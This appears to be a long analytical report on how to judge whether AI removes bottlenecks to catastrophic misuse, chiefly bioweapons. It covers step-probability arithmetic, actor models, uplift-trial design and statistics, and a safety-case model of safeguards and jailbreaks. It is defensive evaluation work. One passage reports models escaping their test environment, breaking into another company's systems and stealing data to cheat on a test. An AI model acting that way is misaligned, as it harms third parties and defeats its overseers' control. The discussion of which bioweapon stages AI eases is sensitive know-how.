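Two analysts can agree on every fact about a project and still name different bottlenecks. In another invented project with two steps, step X takes 30 weeks and works 95 percent of the time, while step Y takes one week and works 10 percent of the time. An analyst who measures time calls X the bottleneck, and one who measures reliability calls it Y.

The right measure depends on what the actor loses when Y fails. An actor who can keep retrying a step that works one time in ten will need ten tries on average, so the two measures can be combined.

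| What a failure at Y costs | Now | X ten times faster | Y certain to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, then another try at Y | 42 weeks on average | 13 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Everything made at X, which the actor has to redo | 326 weeks on average | 42 weeks | 33 weeks |
| The whole project | 9.5% chance of success | 9.5%, but sooner | 95% |

If a failed attempt sets the actor back only a little, the first analyst is right, because the actor can keep retrying Y until it works, and the 30 weeks at X are the main obstacle. If a single failure ends the project, the second analyst is right, because a faster X only makes the probable failure come sooner. In the middle row, both are partly right. The project takes more than six years on average, and help with either step cuts that to less than a year.

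Staying hidden during a cyberattack, which was cheap in Google DeepMind's survey, probably belongs in one of the lower two rows.

The actor would also move up a row in the table if anything reduced what he loses when he fails, even if he was no better at either step. A test of X or Y would not detect this kind of help.

### Other routes to the same end

All of this assumes the actor has to go through C. Suppose he could replace C with another step, C2, which works 8 percent of the time. The route through C2 would then succeed 2.0 percent of the time, against 2.5 percent for the route through C, so an actor with one attempt would choose C.

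A safeguard that blocked C completely would reduce the actor's chance of success by only a fifth, from 2.5 to 2.0 percent. If C were the only route, the same safeguard would reduce that chance to zero. Defenders who count blocking C as a full success are assuming that there is no C2, or that the actor won't find it.

AI can have the same effect by improving the alternative to C. If it raised C2 from 8 to 12 percent and did nothing for C, the actor would switch to C2, and his overall chance of success would rise to 3.0 percent. An analyst who had mapped only the route through C would report no change. An overlooked route can matter even if it is poor now, as long as it is close enough to the best one for AI to push it ahead.

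When there are several routes, the bottleneck that matters is the hardest step on the route that is easiest overall. An actor who can try every route has a better chance of success than one who tries only the easiest. His chance is one minus the chance that all the routes fail, which is about 4.5 percent for these two routes if the failures are unrelated. When each route's chance is small, adding the chances gives nearly the same answer.

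Different actors may also favour different routes. One group might have someone who can do C, while another has the money for C2. A safeguard at C would stop the first group but wouldn't affect the second.

### Small gains at every step

General-purpose AI models rarely help with just one step. A model that is good at explaining, planning and finding mistakes will probably help somewhat with every step. If it makes each of five steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the chance that all five succeed is multiplied by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6.

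That figure assumes that every step has room for the full improvement, but A, B and D in the invented project do not. They stop at 100 percent, while C rises to 15 percent and E to 75 percent. The project's chance of success rises from 2.5 to 11.3 percent, making it about 4.5 times as high. This is still more than twice the gain from doubling C alone, although no single step has changed by much.

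Gains across steps compound only when the steps' chances of success are multiplied together. If AI made every step 1.5 times faster, the whole project would also be 1.5 times faster. If it raised every step's capacity by half, output would rise by half, from 3 to 4.5 a year.

Small gains spread across many steps are hard to detect. A gain of 10 percent at each of five steps compounds to 61 percent overall, but an experiment on any one step would need a great many participants to distinguish a 10 percent gain from chance. An evaluator could run five careful studies, find no significant effect in any, and miss a substantial increase in risk. In a calculation by Righetti, improving just two parts of a chain raises the modelled annual probability from 0.15 to 1.0 percent.

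Walsh applies this arithmetic to data from an experiment. He describes a biological attack as five steps: ideation, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery. He compares each scenario with the same scenario in which the actor has AI. AI increases the risk if it raises the probability or the consequences of an attack, unless the other falls enough to offset the increase.

Walsh based the probabilities on an OpenAI study in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks, each roughly matching one of the steps. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use a chatbot. Biosecurity experts scored the accuracy of the answers out of ten. Walsh used the scores as proxies for the chance of passing each step. He ran a simulation 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for each step and multiplying the five together.

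The average chance of completing all the steps was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. Walsh assumed for simplicity that either attack would kill 100,000 people, so the expected deaths were 500 and 1,700.

The result is compatible with OpenAI's own finding, which Walsh reports, that the chatbot made no statistically significant difference. An equal gain of just 28 percent at each of the five steps is enough to produce a 3.4-fold increase. Multiplying the steps also compounds any noise in the marks, so much of the increase could be due to chance.

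The simulation has other weaknesses. A score of four out of ten for a written answer does not mean a 40 percent chance of completing the task, and Walsh says that making a plan and carrying it out are distinct. Elsewhere in the paper, he treats the same OpenAI study as evidence about ideation alone, which seems the better reading. If so, the simulation has no data for the other four steps.

Walsh concedes that the number of assumptions may limit the method's usefulness for producing figures, and he suggests a rougher alternative, in which experts rate each step low, medium or high. In his own trial ratings for an unskilled actor, the chance of success is already high at ideation and low at acquisition, production and weaponization. He concludes that AI's effect on those three steps may be more important to study than its effect on ideation. As with C and A, the reason is that a step most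 people already pass has little room to improve.

Errors compound in the same way as improvements. An analyst who overestimates each of five chances by a factor of 1.5 will overestimate their product by a factor of about 7.6. The National Academies found a similar problem in a 2006 US government assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the expected deaths from their use. Both the estimated deaths and the ranking depended on assumptions at each of the model's many steps.

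### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The invented project has involved only one actor so far. In Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model, many actors must each pass *N* steps to cause a biological event, and an actor's chance of passing a step depends on its power.

The relationship between power and success is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Actors far too weak for a step have almost no chance. The curve climbs steeply near the level of power that the step demands, and it flattens out close to 100 percent, where more power adds little. One common sigmoid is:

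p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − d)))

Here *x* is the actor's power, *d* is the difficulty of the step and *k* sets how steep the curve is. An actor whose power equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing the step. If all *N* steps are equally hard, the chance of passing them all is *pᴺ*.

The number of actors follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in power makes actors rarer by a constant factor. Weak actors therefore vastly outnumber strong ones.

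Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event did happen, a powerful person or group would probably be behind it, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

An example with invented numbers shows why. It has 10,000 weak actors with a 10 percent chance of passing each step, 100 middling actors with a 50 percent chance, and one strong actor with a 90 percent chance. Each actor tries once, and the table gives the expected number of successes.

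| Steps | 10,000 weak actors | 100 middling actors | 1 strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 0.8 |

The calculation multiplies by a group's size once, but by its chance of passing a step once for every step. Skill therefore matters more than group size in a long chain and less in a short one. Removing steps also raises the total expected successes, from less than one with ten steps to about 126 with two.

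AI could have this effect without removing any step. With five steps, raising the weak group's chance of success at each step from 10 to 20 percent would increase its expected successes from 0.1 to 3.2, the same as the middling group's. An AI system that took over a whole step would shorten the chain. Walsh assumed this would not happen, because in 2024 AI tools could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. His assumption needs rechecking whenever AI systems become able to do longer tasks on their own.

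The outcome is sensitive to the number of strong actors, which nobody knows well. With ten instead of one, the strong group would lead in the five-step row too, with 5.9 expected successes. Both curves are assumptions, and the far end of the power law matters most but has the fewest cases to check it against.

Sandberg and Nelson also looked at steps of unequal difficulty and found that an actor's chance of success depends mostly on the hardest one. Because the chance of passing each step follows a sigmoid curve, an actor strong enough to have some hope at the hardest step will usually be almost certain to pass the easier ones, so they barely lower his overall chance. If the curve is very steep, actors pass every step below their own level and fail every step above it. Only the hardest step then matters, just as only the smallest capacity matters for output.

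Disagreements about which actors to worry about are often disagreements about how many hard steps will remain. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and predicts that most of the risk will come from the many people who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. That view fits a future in which few hard steps remain. Nelson herself has since warned against concentrating on such people, which makes sense if many hard steps will remain. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article in which she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that a "lone wolf virus terrorist" gets too much attention and that states and terrorist groups get too little.

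### Are the steps independent?

Sandberg and Nelson assume that the steps are independent for actors of equal power, so passing one step makes an actor no more likely to pass the next. This assumption is milder than it sounds, because the model already has powerful actors doing better at every step. But actors of equal power can differ in other ways that affect the whole project.

Poor organisation is a bottleneck that affects every phase of a group's work, and more money doesn't fix it. Eukaryote Writes Blog, summarising a book by the biological weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes how secrecy damaged large weapons programmes because senior managers and governments had to rely more on what their subordinates told them. The programmes she studied, including the American, Soviet and Iraqi ones, produced little of military use despite enormous spending.

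Multiplying average pass rates can greatly underestimate how many groups succeed when some groups are better than others at every step. Suppose half of all groups are well run and pass each of five steps 90 percent of the time, while the other half are badly run and pass each step 10 percent of the time. Almost 30 percent of all groups will pass all five steps, and nearly all of those will be well run. But the average pass rate at each step is 50 percent, so an analyst who knows only the averages raises 0.5 to the fifth power and concludes that 3 percent will succeed.

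If AI makes one of the steps certain for everybody, the analyst expects the success rate to double, from about 3 to 6 percent, but the true rate rises by only a ninth, from 29.5 to 32.8 percent. The well-run groups hardly needed the help, and the badly run ones still fail at the other four steps. By assuming independence, the analyst underestimates the project's chance of success by a factor of about nine and greatly exaggerates the proportional effect of removing a bottleneck.

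Rating an actor's power with a single number links the steps too closely, because it implies that an actor who is good at one step is good at all of them. A trained scientist without money and a rich group without a scientist might get the same rating, but AI that supplied expertise would help the rich group far more.

Two steps can also be linked because effort on one reduces the effort needed on the other. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that this is true of finding out how a new biological agent would spread in the real world and dispersing it, so an actor who does less at one stage has to do more at the other. Multiplying separate chances of success for such steps gives the wrong answer, because they behave more like alternative routes than like separate steps that must all succeed.

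Montague also believes that finding out how an agent would spread is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He thinks AI helps little here because the missing information has to come from the real world. He concludes that only well-resourced actors could produce a new agent with catastrophic effects, and that governments should focus on detecting large programmes instead of controlling access for everyone. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he thinks blamed the many weak actors. In their published abstract, however, they name powerful actors as the more likely source and the hardest step as the main limit, which is much closer to his own view.

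His multipliers are theoretical estimates, and he says that empirical data are lacking. They concern new agents with the very worst consequences, so they don't show that weak actors are harmless. But if even the low end of his range is roughly right, a weak actor would still have almost no chance of producing such an agent after multiplying together the effects of five moderate improvements elsewhere in the chain.

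## Judging whether AI removes the bottleneck

Montague thinks AI helps little with the hardest biological step because the missing facts have to come from the real world. AI can help more when a criminal group is short of programmers, because it can write programs. The analyst therefore starts with what the actor lacks and asks whether AI could supply it.

### What software can supply

| What the actor lacks | Software can supply | Software needs people or machines to supply | Software cannot supply |
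|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Published facts, explanations and plans | New measurements of the physical world | Secrets it has never had access to |
| Tacit knowledge | Coaching, and a diagnosis of some mistakes | Practised hands, human or robotic | The hours of practice a person needs |
| Hours of skilled labour | Work at a computer | Work at a bench or on site | Manual work where no person or robot is available |
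| Materials | Information about them | Deliveries from a willing seller | The substance itself |
| Equipment | Designs and control programs | Machines that somebody builds, buys or rents | The hardware itself |
| Access | Entry to some computer systems | Entry to a building, by someone with permission | Legal authority |
| Elapsed physical time | Fewer wasted attempts | Several attempts side by side | A faster natural process |
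| Secrecy | Answers without asking another person | Silence from everyone involved | Certainty that nobody is watching |
| Other people's cooperation | Messages that may persuade them | Face-to-face dealings | Years of trust |
| An audience or buyer | Content and translations | Attention, through platforms and people with followers | A public that wants to listen or buy |

Software can fully supply what an attacker lacks only when the work happens on a computer, as in a cyber operation. CSIS adds that developers can easily check whether code works, so training improves an AI's coding faster than most of its other skills.

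When software is useful only with people or machines, its value depends on the skills and resources the actor already has. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and still get stuck on physical work. An organised group can act on the same information because it can pool skills and facilities. Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

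Elapsed time is easy to misjudge. Suppose a physical process takes three weeks and an actor normally needs six consecutive tries to get it right. If better advice cuts that to two tries, the step shrinks from 18 weeks to 6, but it can't take less than the three weeks one try requires.

AI can make it easier or harder for a group to keep its plans secret. A group that gets its answers from a model instead of from people has fewer people who might inform on it, but it may leave a record with the company that runs the model.

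By easing one shortage, AI can also indirectly ease another. A group that saves a year of programmers' wages can spend the money on equipment. The table is only a first sort, and an analyst who stops there will miss such effects.

### Setting the baseline

Even if AI can supply what an actor lacks, the actor might have been able to get it elsewhere. Developers disagree about which alternatives to compare AI against. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* describes the baselines companies had chosen by May 2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed attackers had funding and up to a year to spend. Amazon used other publicly available research and tools, a baseline that changes as those tools improve.

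In the earlier invented example of novices attempting an abstract task, the new model's gain would be 18 points under a rule like OpenAI's, which compares it with a search engine, but only 3 points under a rule like Amazon's, which compares it with the previous model.

The Frontier Model Forum sees a case for each approach. A fixed year keeps the baseline the same, so a series of small improvements can't add up to a large one unnoticed. But the rest of the world changes too, and a comparison with 2021 eventually won't match any choice that an attacker or a developer faces. A trial with three groups (old tools, current tools and the new model) would allow both comparisons but would need more participants.

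The control group, which is meant to use only older tools, is the harder one to run because its members may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. If 10 percent of people succeed at a task without AI and 30 percent succeed with it, the real gain is 20 points. But if a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 15 percent, and the measured gain falls to 15 points.

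People may also refuse to join a study that requires them to work without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in harmless experiments on software development. Its first study found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 20 percent in early 2025. When it started a larger study that August, so many developers declined to take part for this reason that METR considers the new data unreliable. It thinks the data probably understate how much AI now speeds developers up.

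Choosing a baseline means choosing what help people have without AI, as well as a date. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. They found that some control groups get only basic internet search, while others get human experts or alternative software. A search engine is a fair comparison for an isolated novice, but not for a group that can afford a consultant, because AI gives that group only what the consultant couldn't have done or would have charged too much for.

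### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about a bottleneck is more direct the closer it comes to a real actor attempting the whole project. Knowledge tests are the least direct, followed by realistic task tests, uplift trials, full-length exercises and observed misuse.

**Knowledge tests** show which questions a model can answer. The usual error is to assume that a lack of those answers was what held the actor back. Even if it was, he might not get them from the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. If the testers elicited the model's best performance, a low score is often more informative than a high one, because a model can't provide facts it doesn't have.

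**Realistic task tests** give the model a piece of work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. The task may leave out whatever makes the work hard in practice. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher running a cybersecurity study who worried that its practice environments were too unlike real networks for the results to matter. Testing tasks separately can also miss the difficulty of joining them up, which is where Gemini 3 Pro failed.

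**Uplift trials** involve people, so they capture the confusion and wasted effort that tests of a model alone miss. Readers tend to overgeneralize the results, which cover one model, one group of people and usually one pathway. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on pathways the study didn't test. Another thought that a novice who had never used AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. The model can also change. One team noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while they were still designing their experiment.

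In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had non-experts write attack plans, which specialists graded without knowing who had used AI. The trial measured help with creating a plan separately from help with improving an existing one. To measure help with improving a plan, one group planned with public tools on the first day and revised with the model on the second. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so the extra day could account for some of any improvement.

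**Full-length exercises** take a team through a whole project, or a harmless stand-in for one. They can reveal a bottleneck that nobody thought to test. But they are expensive, so there are few of them, and one gifted or unlucky team can decide the result. The organisers also tend to provide money, materials and permission, and nobody on the team fears arrest. An exercise can't show that any of those things would have stopped a real attacker. (The hardest feasible evaluations, or "limit evals", come up again under setting priorities.)

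**Observed misuse** is the most direct evidence because it involves real actors under real constraints. But it comes last, after some of the harm has occurred, and only when somebody detects it. An absence of known cases may mean that nobody has tried or that nobody has looked. Even when a criminal did use AI, they may not have needed it, so the case doesn't necessarily show that AI removed the bottleneck.

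A careful trial can be more reliable evidence than an incident known only from a company's short statement, even though the incident is more direct. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several sources of evidence, chosen to suit the bottleneck. It considers benchmarks useful for judging whether a model can carry out research by itself, and uplift studies better for judging whether it can help non-experts with troubleshooting.

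Sources can be combined without averaging their numbers. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. They want future studies to report separately on finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Separate results are much more useful for bottleneck analysis than one overall figure, because the actor may be stuck at only one of these.

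### Null results and high scores

A trial that finds no statistically significant effect often doesn't settle whether AI helps. For example, if 5 of 100 people complete a task without AI and 10 of 100 complete it with AI, the success rate has doubled, but with so few successes the difference could easily be luck. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.7 to 5.6, so AI might have reduced success by nearly a third or multiplied it by more than five. Reporting this result as "no uplift" instead of "no significant effect" would therefore be wrong.

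The 153-person laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They report a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

When few participants succeed at a task, a trial needs many people to detect an improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 430 people in each group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total.

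*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05, which would raise the requirement to about 730 people per group. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but with a fixed number of participants it also makes missing a real danger more likely. In a safety test, a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. The paper also recommends estimating the size of an effect instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and that is the better advice for studying misuse.

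When a trial finds no significant uplift from AI, the top of the confidence interval is the largest uplift still consistent with the data. The trial is reassuring if that much uplift would be tolerable, but otherwise it leaves the question open. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for how large an effect the study had the power to detect, which readers need to make this judgment.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a trial of its protocol on volunteers and concludes that uplift studies should abandon significance testing and instead describe how AI changes the way people work. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go-or-no-go answer. Description is probably the best way to find out where people get stuck. But a developer whose policy ties safeguards to "material" uplift has to make a yes-or-no decision, and a description provides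 no estimate of the uplift to compare with the threshold.

High scores can also mislead. In the Amazon study, the model's instructions sometimes earned ratings equivalent to an expert's, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one of four fields, radiological weapons. Good instructions don't guarantee a better plan. Even when a plan gets a better grade, the user may be no more capable, because AI can make an answer longer and more fluent without improving the user's understanding.

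A study can show that AI clearly helps people, but with a step that isn't the bottleneck. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), the computer-based study mentioned earlier, found that AI raised novices' accuracy 4.16-fold. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. The interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance and is not trivial. This is strong evidence that AI helps novices with work at a computer, but not that it helps them with any physical work that follows.

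### Turning saved time into expected harm

If the evidence shows that AI saves an actor time, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work out how much harm would follow. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm and must show that its safeguards keep the risk low.

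They combine two curves. A "time-cost" curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, depending on how long the actor works at it. A "willingness to pay" distribution gives the time that actors are prepared to spend. For any one scenario:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how common it is for actors to spend that long. The integral multiplies each length of attempt's chance of success by how common it is, then adds up the results. Uplift is the expected harm with the AI system minus the expected harm without it. (The printed formula for harm without AI contains the with-AI curve, evidently by mistake, since Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for that case.)

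To account for safeguards, the developer pays a red team to try to get forbidden answers out of the model and records how long each answer takes. Adding that time shifts the curve to the right. An actor who would have needed six months to reach a given chance of success now needs six months plus the time spent evading safeguards.

In the invented example below, safeguards double the time an actor needs. An actor who works for 12 months therefore gets only as far as they would have in 6 months with an unrestricted model.

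| Time the actor will spend | Attempts per year | Chance without AI | Chance with AI, no safeguards | Chance with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.8** | **5.6** | **2.2** |

The model adds 4.8 successes a year without safeguards and 1.4 with them. The safeguards remove about 70 percent of the uplift, but the project still succeeds nearly three times as often as it did before the model existed.

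More than half of the uplift, with or without safeguards, comes from actors who will work for six months. Most people give up too early for AI to help them much, and the most persistent are rare. The uplift estimate therefore depends heavily on how long would-be attackers persevere, which the developer has to estimate by surveying experts.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, admit that some are false, and argue that a developer can make them all conservative. Three are especially important for bottlenecks.

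If an actor can't get a material he needs, his chance of success stays near zero however long he works, and saving him time on other steps doesn't help. Some analysts overlook this because they assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An analyst who draws the chance of success as a curve rising steadily with time is assuming that no such obstacle exists.

They also assume a fixed number of attempts. If people made another 100 attempts a year because the project had become easier, and their patience varied in the same way, the expected successes with safeguards would double to 4.4, and the uplift would be 3.6 instead of 1.4.

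Finally, they assume that actors keep making the same requests however long the safeguards delay them. This can make a model appear to lower the risk when it is only useless to the actor. Suppose safeguards slowed the work so much that a year with the model achieved only what a month would with an unrestricted one. The 12-month actor's chance of success would be 1 percent, lower than the 5 percent he has without AI. In reality, he would stop using the model. The analyst should give each actor the higher of his chances with and without the model, so that delays from safeguards never make uplift negative.

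Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the invented figures show how easily changing the inputs changes the result. The model may be more useful for comparing ways a developer could respond. In one of their simulations, somebody publishes a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. Risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit because attackers need time to finish their projects, so a developer who responds within one month is fast enough. They admit that the argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

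### Three effects under one name

The same uplift figure can result from very different changes. Suppose a harmful project succeeds 10 times a year and AI raises that to 40. Thirty people who couldn't have done it without AI might now succeed once each. The ten people who already could might each succeed four times instead of once. Or one person might add the 30 extra successes by leaving the work to AI systems that run all day.

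Rodriguez and colleagues use "capability uplift" for AI enabling new actors and "throughput uplift" for AI making existing actors faster. An analyst can test for the first by checking whether novices with AI complete a task they normally fail, and for the second by timing people who can already do it. Measuring both requires both groups, because novices' results reveal little or nothing about professionals' speed, and professionals could already do the task.

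Neither trial measures what happens when AI replaces the actor's labour, because both put a person in charge. The difference can be large. In Zhang's experiment, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices' results understated what the models could do unaided. The models' own scores also overstated how well a novice would do with their help.

An incident in July 2026 shows the labour effect without any malicious user. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and taken information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. A study comparing people with and without AI would have missed this ability, because no person was attempting the break-in.

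Partial automation helps some actors far more than others. If AI can do 95 of the 100 hours of expert work that a project takes, an expert can complete twenty projects in the time one used to take, but a novice who can't do the other five hours still can't finish one. If a later model can do those five hours too, the expert saves another five hours per project, while the novice can complete the project for the first time, provided he has everything else it needs. CSIS recommends that evaluators record which human interventions remain. Here that record would be more informative than the share of work automated, because the novice can't finish the project until AI can do the last five hours.

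## Biological weapons

A biological attack requires five broad stages: intent, planning, acquisition, production and release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which compares the main AI developers' safety policies, divides the process into slightly more stages and sorts the barriers by type. Information is the main barrier to planning, while the later stages depend more on physical access and practised skill. The last column of the table is a rough reading of the evidence so far.

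| Stage | Main kind of barrier | Help from AI language models |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Few people want to cause mass death | Little evidence either way |
| Planning | Information | Substantial |
| Acquisition | Physical controls and checks on buyers | Mostly information |
| Production | Practised skill, teamwork and facilities | Modest and uncertain |
| Release | Physical and operational difficulty | No direct measurement |

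Analysts often leave out intent, although a lack of it probably stops more people than all the other stages combined. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

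AI could increase the number of capable attackers without making anyone more violent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in a million would attempt an attack and one in 100,000 has enough training. If willingness and training are unrelated, a population of a billion adults contains 1,000 willing people and 10,000 trained people, but on average 0.01 people who are both. If AI lowered the training required so that one adult in 1,000 had enough, that average would rise to one person.

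Motive and training are probably related, since years of study may put off some dangerous people and colleagues may notice others. But the example still shows why Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about malicious people of average ability. How justified that worry is depends on how much of a biologist's training AI can replace.

AI can replace some of what biologists learn from reading. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that typing a question and getting all the information put together is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, agrees that AI helps with research and planning but argues that the physical stages still require equipment and years of hands-on experience. Analysts disagree most about the hands-on experience.

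### Is tacit knowledge the bottleneck?

Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technology after another would "de-skill" biological weapons work, letting untrained people do what once took specialists. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) argues that people who make these predictions confuse having instructions with being able to carry them out. In her view, the main obstacles have been building up tacit knowledge, adapting methods to local conditions and integrating the stages of a programme.

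Her best evidence comes from the Soviet anthrax programme. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon from the documents. They filled the gaps only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and its version still differed from the original. The factory meant to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed the weapon's designers on site.

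The Stepnogorsk case comes close to a natural experiment. The facility had instructions, samples and the backing of a superpower, so something else must have been missing. But an AI model, unlike a document, can answer questions and respond to a description of what has gone wrong, so the case is better evidence against relying on written protocols than against relying on AI. It also concerns military production, which is more demanding than many terrorist plots.

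Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have skills from years of practice, some of them unconscious. A team has knowledge that no single member fully possesses, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. An organisation has habits that help its staff learn from one another or stop them. An AI model might coach an individual, but it is harder to see how it could replace what a team learns by working together. Covert programmes also often start with little relevant expertise.

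The best-known terrorist case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members tried to release anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 but harmed nobody. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* attributes the failure to mistakes at several stages that people with the right experience would have caught. It compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

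A reader who has worked with DNA replied under the essay that this was a slight exaggeration. The reader argued that ordinary coordination and first-year university chemistry are enough for most of the laboratory work Olvera describes, and that Aum was so incompetent that another group might not fail as it did. The reader cited the Rajneeshee movement's 1984 attack in Oregon as a more methodical effort that did make people ill. However, that attack killed nobody and was far less ambitious than Aum's. The two groups had different bottlenecks partly because they aimed to do different amounts of harm.

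In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) present the fullest case that analysts overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a working explosive, along with past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these cases they list elements of technical success that a language model can put into words. They also report conversations in which, they say, three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. They conclude that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may give false reassurance.

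The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up. Chemistry may also be more forgiving than biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually does little harm in a chemical process, whereas a stray microbe multiplies. The conversations test whether a model can give correct instructions, but they can't establish that a novice could follow them.

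Part of the disagreement is about what "tacit knowledge" covers. Brent and McKelvey mostly ask whether a motivated person can complete a technical task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether an organisation can take a weapon through every stage, and she complains that other analysts reduce tacit knowledge to tips that could be written down. Both views could be right, because tacit knowledge might be a minor obstacle in a single laboratory task but a decisive one when a group has to join the stages together.

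Experiments on harmless tasks could test the narrower claim. Researchers could give one group of novices the internet, a second an AI model, a third written instructions checked by experts, and a fourth a teacher at the bench. If the checked instructions worked almost as well as the teacher, the main obstacle must have been missing or wrong information. If only the novices with a teacher succeeded, the main obstacle was tacit knowledge. Testing the wider claim would require whole teams to take a harmless project through several linked stages, with and without AI. Companies that move a manufacturing process from one factory to another, as they often do, could also record how much of the transfer still depends on visits by the original staff.

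### Writing a plan and carrying it out

The experiments so far compare fewer conditions, but they are relevant to the dispute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes the study of written work mentioned earlier, in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure.

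Having 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol is different from being 4.7 times as likely to write one. If, hypothetically, 20 percent of people wrote a feasible protocol without AI, 54 percent would do so with it. If 50 percent did so without AI, about 82 percent would with it. Either would be a large improvement. The institute scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential. It had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale was sound.

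In the largest public trial of physical work, by Hong and colleagues, 153 people spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and nobody could ask a person for help.

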